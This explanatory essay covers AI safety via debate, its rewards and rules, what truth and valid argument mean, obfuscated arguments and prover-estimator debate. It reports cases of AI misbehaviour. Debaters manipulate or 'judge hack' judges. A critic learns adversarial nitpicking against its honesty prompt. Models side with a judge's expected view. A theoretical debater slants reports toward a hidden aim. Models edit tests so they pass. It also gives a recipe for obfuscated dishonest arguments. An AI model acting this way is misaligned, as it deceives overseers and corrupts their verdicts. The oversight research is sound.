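# Truth, valid argument and manipulation as goals of a debating AI

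## How AI debate works and what a debater is rewarded for

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and most later experiments use their setup or a close variant.

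Debate addresses the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge, which researchers call scalable oversight. Developers commonly train models by having people compare outputs, then pushing the model towards the ones they prefer. This only works if the raters can recognise a good output. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still recognise success. On harder tasks they can't do even that, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. A layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look will get answers that look good, but can't tell whether they are right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the same problem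 with any AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

Debate brings in a second AI to find the flaws. Since the second AI may be wrong about a flaw, the first gets to answer, and the two keep arguing until they reach a point the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice who sees a single move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first can reply, and when the game is over the novice only has to count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, likens the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

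### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won. This decision is the verdict.
5. The verdict fixes the rewards. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

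The standard example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the judge cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. The other, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again.

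The debate should end when one debater has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind, and concedes. The judge's confidence is a poor signal for stopping, since in this example the judge could have felt sure after hearing "Bali" and then sure of the opposite after hearing about the passport. A debater also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

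The judge sees only one line of attack and reply out of a very large number of possible ones, not a side-by-side comparison of Alaska, Bali and Hawaii. The judge therefore has to trust that two strong opponents picked the line that mattered. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only if the loser was really raising the relevant criticisms.

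For this reason, the proposal uses debate mainly for training. The debates supply a training signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase, and after enough debates the model should have learned to open with answers it can defend. A user can then ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate. The model is usually trained through self-play, competing against copies of itself. This keeps the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

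Training normally changes only the debaters. A judge model whose parameters stay fixed while they learn is called a frozen judge. In the 2018 paper's one machine-learning experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand and then froze it. They argued that training the judge and debaters together would have assumed access to the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. When the intended judge is human, a model trained to imitate human verdicts can do most of the judging, since people's time is expensive.

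### What the judge is told and what the reward records

Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They also suggested that the judge credit a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified, and punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it.

All of these instructions go to the judge. The reward contains only the result. In the notation of Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater's task objective is a function equal to 1 if that debater wins and 0 if it loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a smoother version at Google DeepMind. They sampled the judge model eight times on each debate and paid Alice the share of votes in Alice's favour, *r*, and Bob the remainder,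 1 − *r*. Six votes out of eight for Alice gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before any deductions for breaking format or length rules. (These rewards add up to one and not to zero, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum and leaves the incentives as they were.)

Usefulness and truth therefore affect the reward only through the judge's reading of the debate. When the judge picks a false answer, the debater who defended it gets the full reward, and training makes whatever that debater did more likely next time. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty from which to compute such a reward, and two debaters who can both gain could agree on a consistent pair of lies. Their method depends instead on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

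Experimenters can tell when the judge's verdict is wrong because they choose questions with a known correct answer, the ground truth, and keep it from the judge. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with reference answers. In their debate runs, they used these answers only to measure accuracy, not to set the reward, because debate is meant for situations where there is no answer key. An answer key can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that some of their questions were arguable or contained mistakes, and that some of the supplied answers were incorrect.

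A debater can earn the same verdict by pursuing any of three goals:

- Finding the truth means working out the correct answer and defending it.
- Giving valid arguments means offering the judge reasoning that the judge can follow and whose conclusion follows from its premises.
- Manipulating the judge means changing the judge's belief through some weakness in the judge, and not through reasons that bear on the question.

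If Bob wins the holiday debate by arguing for Bali, the reward is the same in each of three cases. Bali may really be the better trip. Or Bob may have argued that the passport will come in time because the service takes two weeks and the flight is in three. That argument is valid, but if the two-week figure is out of date, the judge reasons correctly to a false conclusion. The argument is then not sound, because a sound argument is valid and also has true premises. Or Bob may have noticed that the judge is cold and tired in February and talked about beaches until the judge stopped thinking about the passport.

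### The same worry in several wordings

Several authors have drawn this distinction. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues hoped that being convincing would come to mean revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints, not "misleading salesmanship". They also devoted a section to the concern that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, and conceded that it resembles training for deception. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) noted that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as it might in the software, or try bribery or coercion.

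In 2020, a reader of early results from debates between people asked whether training would make AIs good at convincing humans, when the aim was to make them good at convincing humans of the truth. Filan put a similar question to Barnes in 2021, noting that a convincing argument is not necessarily valid. Barnes agreed that this was a problem and thought many of the faults people first think of could be fixed, for instance by banning certain kinds of rhetoric or having monitors watch for suspicious persuasion, but was not confident that the method would be fine overall. More recent papers use the term "judge hacking" for a debater's exploitation of the judge's systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to exploitation of human judges' biases and prior beliefs.

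These wordings are similar but make different distinctions. The reader in 2020 contrasted persuasion with truth, Filan contrasted it with validity, and Irving and colleagues contrasted two ways of persuading. Reducing these to a single contrast between good and bad debating leaves out the valid argument with a false premise, which is not a discovery of the truth but not necessarily a manipulation either. Treating truth, valid argument and manipulation as three separate goals includes that case.

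### Assigned sides and the single adviser

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the correct one, so neither has to lie. Experiments usually remove this choice. Irving and colleagues themselves made one player honest and the other a liar in their tests, partly because human players might be inclined to tell the truth, and partly because an honest player who beats every liar would show that honesty is the best strategy. Carro and colleagues likewise gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. This design makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure, but it also means that one debater can win only by convincing the judge of a falsehood.

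Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and had the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time. In Carro and colleagues' version, the judge can question the consultant before deciding. In open consultancy, a variant described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the consultant picks the answer to argue for. Carro and colleagues regard consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where one model presents its work and nobody argues back. If a judge does better after debate than after consultancy, the opponent presumably helped.

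### Three meanings of "goal"

A debater's "goal" can mean what its prompt tells it to do, what it is rewarded for, or what the trained model has learned to pursue. These can differ within a single experiment, and inferring one from another causes a good deal of confusion.

Debaters' instructions vary widely. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt in which winning is "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". That instruction agrees with the rules of the game. One of the prompts that Kenton and colleagues wrote for Bob, the critic of Alice's solutions, instead called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It told him to confirm Alice's solution whenever it was correct and described misleading the judge as a failure of the role.

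Bob's reward was still 1 − *r*, which did not match the prompt. If Alice had solved the problem correctly, Bob said so and all eight votes went to Alice, Bob's reward was 0. If Bob raised a spurious objection and two of the eight votes changed sides, the reward was 0.25. Early in training Bob often conceded, as the prompt required, but the reward overrode this instruction, and by late training Bob rarely did. Kenton and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which asked Bob for the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. Training ended in the same adversarial nitpicking with both prompts.

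That finding, which comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, is good evidence about behaviour in one training set-up but weaker evidence about what goal Bob had learned. A model with the goal of winning the judge's vote and a model with a fixed habit of objecting would produce much the same transcripts here. Their behaviour would differ only in a setting where objecting loses votes. Experiments without training can measure how judges respond to arguments, but they cannot show what debaters would learn if they were rewarded according to the verdict. Carro and colleagues' experiment has this limitation, because its debaters, two instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were prompted but not trained on the verdicts.

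AI safety researchers draw a related distinction between outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour, and inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what the reward was meant to encourage. The online post that accompanies *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* presents debate as a possible solution to outer alignment. It relies on continued training during use to handle inner alignment well enough, and only in low-stakes settings.

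Holland and colleagues give a formal reason to distinguish what a debater is rewarded for from what it pursues. They write the quantity a debater might be maximising as *U* = Φ + λΨ, where Φ is the task objective, winning; Ψ scores some further effect of the debate on what the judge learns; and λ is the weight the debater gives to that effect. Many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose the ones that raise Ψ while lowering Φ little or not at all. In their mathematical model of one debate protocol, a debater slants its numerical reports too slightly to affect the outcome, but over many rounds the slants give the judge information about an unrelated question. The result is theoretical, and they did not train a debater to do this. But it means that a debater could win every time, always for the correct answer, while pursuing something the reward doesn't measure.

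## The first goal, finding the truth

The debater in Holland and colleagues' model always defends the correct answer and still slants the figures it reports. Whether it counts as truthful depends on what has to be true. Writers on debate use "truth" and "honesty" for at least four different conditions:

1. The debater's answer is correct.
2. The judge's verdict is correct, meaning that the judge sides with a debater whose answer is correct.
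3. Every statement the debater makes along the way is true.
4. The debater is sincere, meaning that it says only what it believes.

A debater has the goal of finding the truth if it defends an answer because the answer is correct, and would have defended a different one had the facts been different. A correct answer doesn't guarantee any of the other three conditions, although papers often conflate correctness with them. Buhl and colleagues, for example, define honesty as "outputting correct answers". That suits their purpose of limiting how often a system gives wrong answers. But under this definition a debater is dishonest whenever it makes a sincere mistake, and one that lies still counts as honest if its answer happens to be correct.

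### Cases in which one condition holds and another fails

A debater can lie while defending the right answer. In one debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, two people who had read a science-fiction story argued about it before a judge who saw only the passages they quoted. The question was how the character Perat related to Evelyn, and the correct answer was that he trusted her because she had fooled him. The debater defending this answer blamed another woman for a killing Evelyn had committed. The opponent replied that only Evelyn and Perat had been on the balcony, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues print the transcript under the heading "Honest debater lies" because they call whoever has the correct answer the "honest debater". In another debate, the debater with the correct answer made false statements without lying, because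 they had misread the story.

True statements can also support a false answer. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, both players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player named the true digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel each. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that fitted the wrong digit, and with six pixels revealed in total, it won on about 11% of the images. Fives passed for eights especially easily, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show that the image was dark where an eight would have a stroke.

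A correct answer and a correct verdict can rest on bad reasoning. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on Alice's final answer to a mathematics problem and to disregard how Alice got there. Alice would therefore not be penalized for two mistakes that cancel out. This rule also makes judging harder, because a judge who spots a mistake in the working can't conclude that the answer is wrong and has to solve the problem again.

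Sincerity is the hardest of the four to check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that debate experiments usually equate lying with defending the wrong answer, whereas a lie also requires that the speaker disbelieve it. They tried to measure belief directly by asking four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and taking each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145. Then they described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely departed from their earlier answers when no judge was described. Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak, and a model may repeat an answer out of habit rather than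 belief. Still, the models' choice of side clearly depended on the judge.

They also argue that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer could defend it as well as its opponent defends the true one, which would undermine the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This argument seems too strong for questions with checkable answers, because an opponent refutes a false statement by showing that it conflicts with the facts, whether or not the speaker believes it. Shared beliefs are a more serious problem, because in self-play the two debaters probably make the same mistakes, so neither may think of the objection that matters.

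The four conditions can also place conflicting demands on the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish exposed lies, and if lies are easier to refute than truths, a perfect debater facing such a judge would never lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because their debaters were skilled but not perfect, and because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges still punished obvious lies, and in the debate about Evelyn and Perat this led to the wrong verdict.

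### What the rules allow a debater to aim for

A debater can have truth as its goal only if it may choose its answer. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that a debater defending the wrong answer beats an equally strong opponent defending the right one, ignoring any advantage from speaking first or last.

If the debaters choose freely and both give the right answer, each wins half the time. A debater that switches to the wrong answer wins with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.2, switching lowers its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, so it has a good reason to find out which answer is right.

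If the experimenter assigns the sides, the debater that draws the wrong answer wins with probability 0.2 and can't switch, even if it knows the right answer. It can only try to raise *p*, and training rewards it for doing so. Its opponent defends the right answer but doesn't have truth as its goal either, because it would have defended the wrong answer if the draw had gone the other way.

Kenton and colleagues' training experiment combined the two arrangements. Alice chose the answer and so could aim for the truth, but Bob could not, because Bob was rewarded only for opposing that answer. Preliminary runs that allowed a draw, which might have solved this problem, did no better than training Alice without a critic.

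Irving and colleagues defend free choice under the heading "No one is forced to lie". They contrast their game with court cases and competitive debates, where advocates must argue the side they are given. They argue that a game with no designated liar doesn't explicitly train a model to deceive. It also spares the designers from defining in advance what counts as fooling a human, which they would have to do to reward a debater for it.

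When debaters can choose which answer to defend, neither has to lie, but a debater can still win by lying successfully. If the wrong answer matches something the judge already believes, *p* may be above one half, and then both debaters do best by giving the wrong answer. In that case, the judge cannot reach a correct verdict.

### Why experimenters assign sides anyway

When both debaters give the same answer, the judge's choice between them doesn't show whether the judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Michael and colleagues therefore assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one in every debate. This also made their debates comparable with consultancy, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time in both.

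People used debate to find the truth before AI existed. Heckett (2025) observes in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* that people often ask two parties with no stake in a matter to argue opposite sides, because they expect the party on the right side to have more and better arguments.

Assigning a debater to lie also gives honest debaters practice in answering lies. Michael and colleagues warn against giving the dishonest role to models already trained to be helpful and honest, because they lie badly. Strong dishonest strategies might then appear only in much more capable systems, when honest debaters have never learned to answer them. Letting debaters choose whether to lie carries a similar risk. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, then one returns to lying and wins for a while.

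Assigned sides don't show what happens when a model argues for an answer it would have given anyway. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced open debate to study this. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would choose if asked directly, and the other defends the opposite answer. This tests whether a model that is wrong can persuade the judge, in which case training on the verdict would reinforce its mistake. In the 2018 proposal both debaters choose their answers freely, but in open debate the opponent has to disagree with the protagonist, so it must defend a wrong answer whenever the protagonist is right.

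### Questions that nobody can settle

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate fully. If a debater can win only by giving an answer, it will guess when it doesn't know, and the judge can't distinguish the guess from a worked-out answer. This is why Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward admissions of ignorance, but only justified ones. A debater could otherwise claim ignorance on every question, so its opponent must be able to win by showing that the ignorance isn't justified.

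In the holiday debate, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali, and Alice would have to respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge couldn't weigh against it. If she had none, her claim would fail. The test is clearer in a board game. Suppose a debate allows 100 moves and Alice claims that the game will take longer than that to decide. Bob plays to win quickly and Alice plays to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was false. Otherwise it stands.

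It is hard to decide how much justification the judge should demand for an admission of ignorance. If the judge is too easily satisfied, debaters can win by arguing that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless. Demanding too much makes them go back to guessing. Developers would notice too many admissions of ignorance by counting them. Irving and colleagues point out that too few would be harder to notice, because Alice might wrongly claim knowledge while Bob is unable to win by saying so.

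Michael and colleagues instead let judges express uncertainty by giving a probability for each answer. The scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting what they believed, so a confusing debate could end at 50% each. The debaters still had to defend their assigned answers. This safeguard also depends on judges accurately assessing their own certainty, and these judges were overconfident when they felt at least 90% sure.

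In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) build uncertainty into one debater's role. Alice, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw in the other's position, so he doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. For example, if Alice submits a computer program with a bug that neither can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work, and Alice must supply tests to show that these probabilities are too low.

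An honest debater can lose with a correct argument when small doubts about its steps add up. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps, all of them necessary. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument is about 82% likely to hold. If each is 95% likely, the figure drops to about 36%. Alice may be unable to show that 95% is unreasonable, and can then lose even though her argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments of any kind, but their guarantee for an honest Alice covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the steps. Their protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't separate them from false ones. Buhl and colleagues accept the same limitation in their safety case. A question with only unstable arguments gets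 no answer. This is safe, but the method is of little use if it happens often.

Carro and colleagues' moral dilemmas pose a different problem because they have no agreed correct answer. The debater's answer and the verdict can't be correct in the way a mathematical answer can be, so the only remaining standards are whether the debater's statements are true and whether it is sincere. Buhl and colleagues leave questions of value out of their safety case.

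### The missing labels

The most direct way to make debaters seek the truth would be to reward them for finding it. That requires a label for each training question, meaning a record of the right answer from which a program can compute the reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) names rewards of this kind, such as those based on numerical solutions, machine-checkable proofs and automated tests for code, as a main driver of recent AI progress. But where labels exist, developers don't need a debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate is most needed for tasks such as summarising very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values, which have no labels.

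Michael and colleagues face the same problem when they compare debate with an inquisitorial legal system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates the case. Such a magistrate seems a better model for an AI than two hostile advocates, but developers would have to reward the AI directly for seeking the truth, and they turned to debate because they don't know how to do that.

Each of the four conditions would need a different kind of label. An answer key is enough to check answers and verdicts. Checking every statement would require a reliable fact-checker, and checking sincerity would require a better way to find out what a model believes than asking it the same question five times.

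Even an answer key is an imperfect label. When Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the marked answers afterwards, they called about 10% of them ambiguous and another 3% wrong. In these experiments, the "correct" answer is the one the question's writer had in mind. No one has chosen the answer to a real user's question in advance, and an ambiguous question may have different right answers depending on why the user is asking. Automated tests are imperfect too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that models sometimes edit the tests so that they always pass.

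Buhl and colleagues try to avoid the need for labels by checking the method of debate rather than its individual answers. They imagine a process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. This process would be far too large to run, but they hypothesise that its answers would be mostly true. If they could prove that a short debate gives nearly the same answers, they could trust the debate without labels. The hypothesis is open to doubt, partly for reasons they list themselves. An experienced researcher's sense of which project will succeed may be accurate but impossible to defend step by step. An argument that uses one word in two senses may survive because each judge sees only a single step.

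Without labels, developers also can't tell when further training has started to make the answers worse, so they don't know when to stop. Researchers who test debate on labelled questions have to assume that the results carry over to questions without labels. Kenton and colleagues consider this a limitation of their experiment. They think a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible argument on subjective questions than in mathematics.

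## The second goal, giving valid arguments that convince

Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on the reasons the debaters give. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. It is convincing if it raises the judge's confidence in the conclusion. Validity depends only on the argument, but whether the argument convinces also depends on what the judge already knows and believes. A debater with this goal therefore has to reason validly and also suit the argument to the judge.

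An argument can be valid but unconvincing, or convincing but invalid, and neither quality guarantees a true conclusion. "Every number that ends in 7 is prime, 27 ends in 7, so 27 is prime" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, because its first premise is false. "Every prime above 2 is odd, 17 is odd, so 17 is prime" has a true conclusion but is invalid, since the same reasoning would make 15 prime. If the judge overlooks the gap, the verdict is correct but training reinforces a fallacy. A valid proof that 97 is prime only has to show that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, but a child who hasn't learned division can't follow that proof or any other.

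Outside mathematics, premises usually make a conclusion likely rather than certain. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters here state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. An argument is then valid if the confidence in its conclusion follows from the confidence in its premises. They wanted such debates tested in experiments before anyone trusted them, because people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

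### Checking a step without understanding it

A judge can sometimes see that an argument is valid without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that one lemma contains the first mistake, Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. Both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, and rule for Bob. Alice can't then reject one of the premises, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

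Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. People may be poor at following logic in words they don't know, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a debate of 100 and still fail to follow the whole argument. In theory that judge is good enough, like the novice who counts the score in Go. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do the same with arguments.

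One kind of hidden flaw turned up in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates at OpenAI in which people who knew physics argued about physics problems before judges who knew less. The judges chosen had answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. One problem asked what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt. Barnes told Filan that a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with its air bubble. Each step looked fine by itself, but the argument was invalid because it needed both meanings.

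Their remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the developers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which meaning would now be convenient.

### Knowledge that resists argument

Some knowledge can't be turned into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and debate is suited to the first. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model picked up because it seemed reasonable and kept working throughout training. The model could try to defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. But the debaters won't remember how the rule did on each example, and the judge can't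 go back through all the data.

Human experts often have good reason to believe things they can't prove to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will work out cleanly, without being able to prove it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more answers than they could establish with 90% confidence using steps a layperson can check.

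Barnes was somewhat hopeful, since people may find their own reasoning opaque partly because they have had little reason to make it transparent, whereas debate would reward a model for reasoning it can explain. But the same reward also gives a model a reason to abandon a true answer it can't argue for. Barnes and Christiano therefore looked for a separate method, called imitative generalisation or "learning the prior", that would let people trust what a model has learned from data without debating each case.

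### Counting primes by halves

In some problems, every true answer has an argument that a weak judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some very large number. Testing one number is quick, but there are far too many to test them all. In the debate, Alice states the total for the whole range and for each half, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the whole. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a half with a false total, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

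Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The debate might run as follows.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | True total | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 from 13 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 from 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

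The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and 20 would be enough for about a million, because doubling the range adds only one halving.

Every step of Alice's argument is valid, since each total follows from its two parts, but the debate exposes a false premise. Alice can choose which half to put the error in, but she can't remove it. If her total is correct and she splits it honestly, Bob loses whichever half he picks because neither is false, so in this debate the argument for the truth wins either way.

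This depends on Bob knowing which half is false, so he has to count the primes himself. Even the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time roughly proportional to the square root of the range, which is far too slow for numbers hundreds of digits long. Their theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The halving method also works for a long simulation if each step has only one correct outcome. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, and Bob picks the half with the mistake. If each step is random, Alice can choose a slightly lucky outcome every time. The final result is then extremely improbable, but Bob can't point to a wrong step because each one is plausible.

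### Arguments with an error nobody can find

A small change to the prime-counting debate makes it fail. Let *x* be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Alice can still argue that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers below *x* into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring *x*, which neither debater can do. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks into smaller ones.

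An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in ordinary physics, even after they had improved the rules to deal with evasion and ambiguity and had debaters set out their claims as a tree, with each claim resting on the claims below it. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, including problems about a ball on a string and a circular train track. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half of the tree contained the error.

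Their recipe starts with the answer the debater must defend. The debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports both statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or accumulated so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

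A version in formal logic shows how quickly the error becomes hard to find. Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so the argument is valid. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and each has a 50% chance of being the false one. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Alice can split each claim again using a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will find it true more than 99.9% of the time.

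The honest debater's best reply to a long dishonest argument is that each step has a small chance of being wrong and one of them must be. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both debates, the judge sees one side vouching for a complicated argument and the other insisting it contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but it will almost always be correct in the dishonest argument too.

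The judge could tell honest arguments from dishonest ones if the dishonest ones looked different. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring argument would fool anyone, since the honest side could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. In the physics debates they found no such difference. Honest arguments there were also long, and many of their steps had to be right. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each, even though less than half of each tree was filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom to side with the honest debater. An honest debater may sense that the other argument is suspicious, but that sense often comes from recognizing patterns, in a way the debater can't lay out for a judge.

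The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that someone with practice could produce them at will, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. In 2025 Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe fails for many questions, and that the honest players in the physics debates could have done better by using several independent lines of evidence.

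If the problem is general, a judge could trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. These arguments are either short or so robust that they fail only when many of their steps are wrong. The debaters could also write out the whole argument for a checker to read, but that gives up the main attraction of debate, which was to settle a huge argument by following one path through it.

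### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice receives a small reward that is larger the more probability Bob puts on her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
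3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with larger rewards.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

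Suppose Bob calls a claim 90% likely, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply it is only 60% likely. If Alice had already said 90% was too high, she gains in proportion to the difference, 0.3, and if she had said it was too low, she loses the same amount.

Now suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only about 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, it will be off by about 0.01. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't say where Bob is wrong.

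Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and who needs only a bounded multiple of her computing power. That multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the guarantee is useful only when rounds have few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but does not show whether training would find him.

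An honest Alice can count on winning only under two assumptions. One is provability, which means that she can correctly answer every subclaim her argument might lead to. A model that reaches a conclusion only through a rule of thumb doesn't meet this condition.

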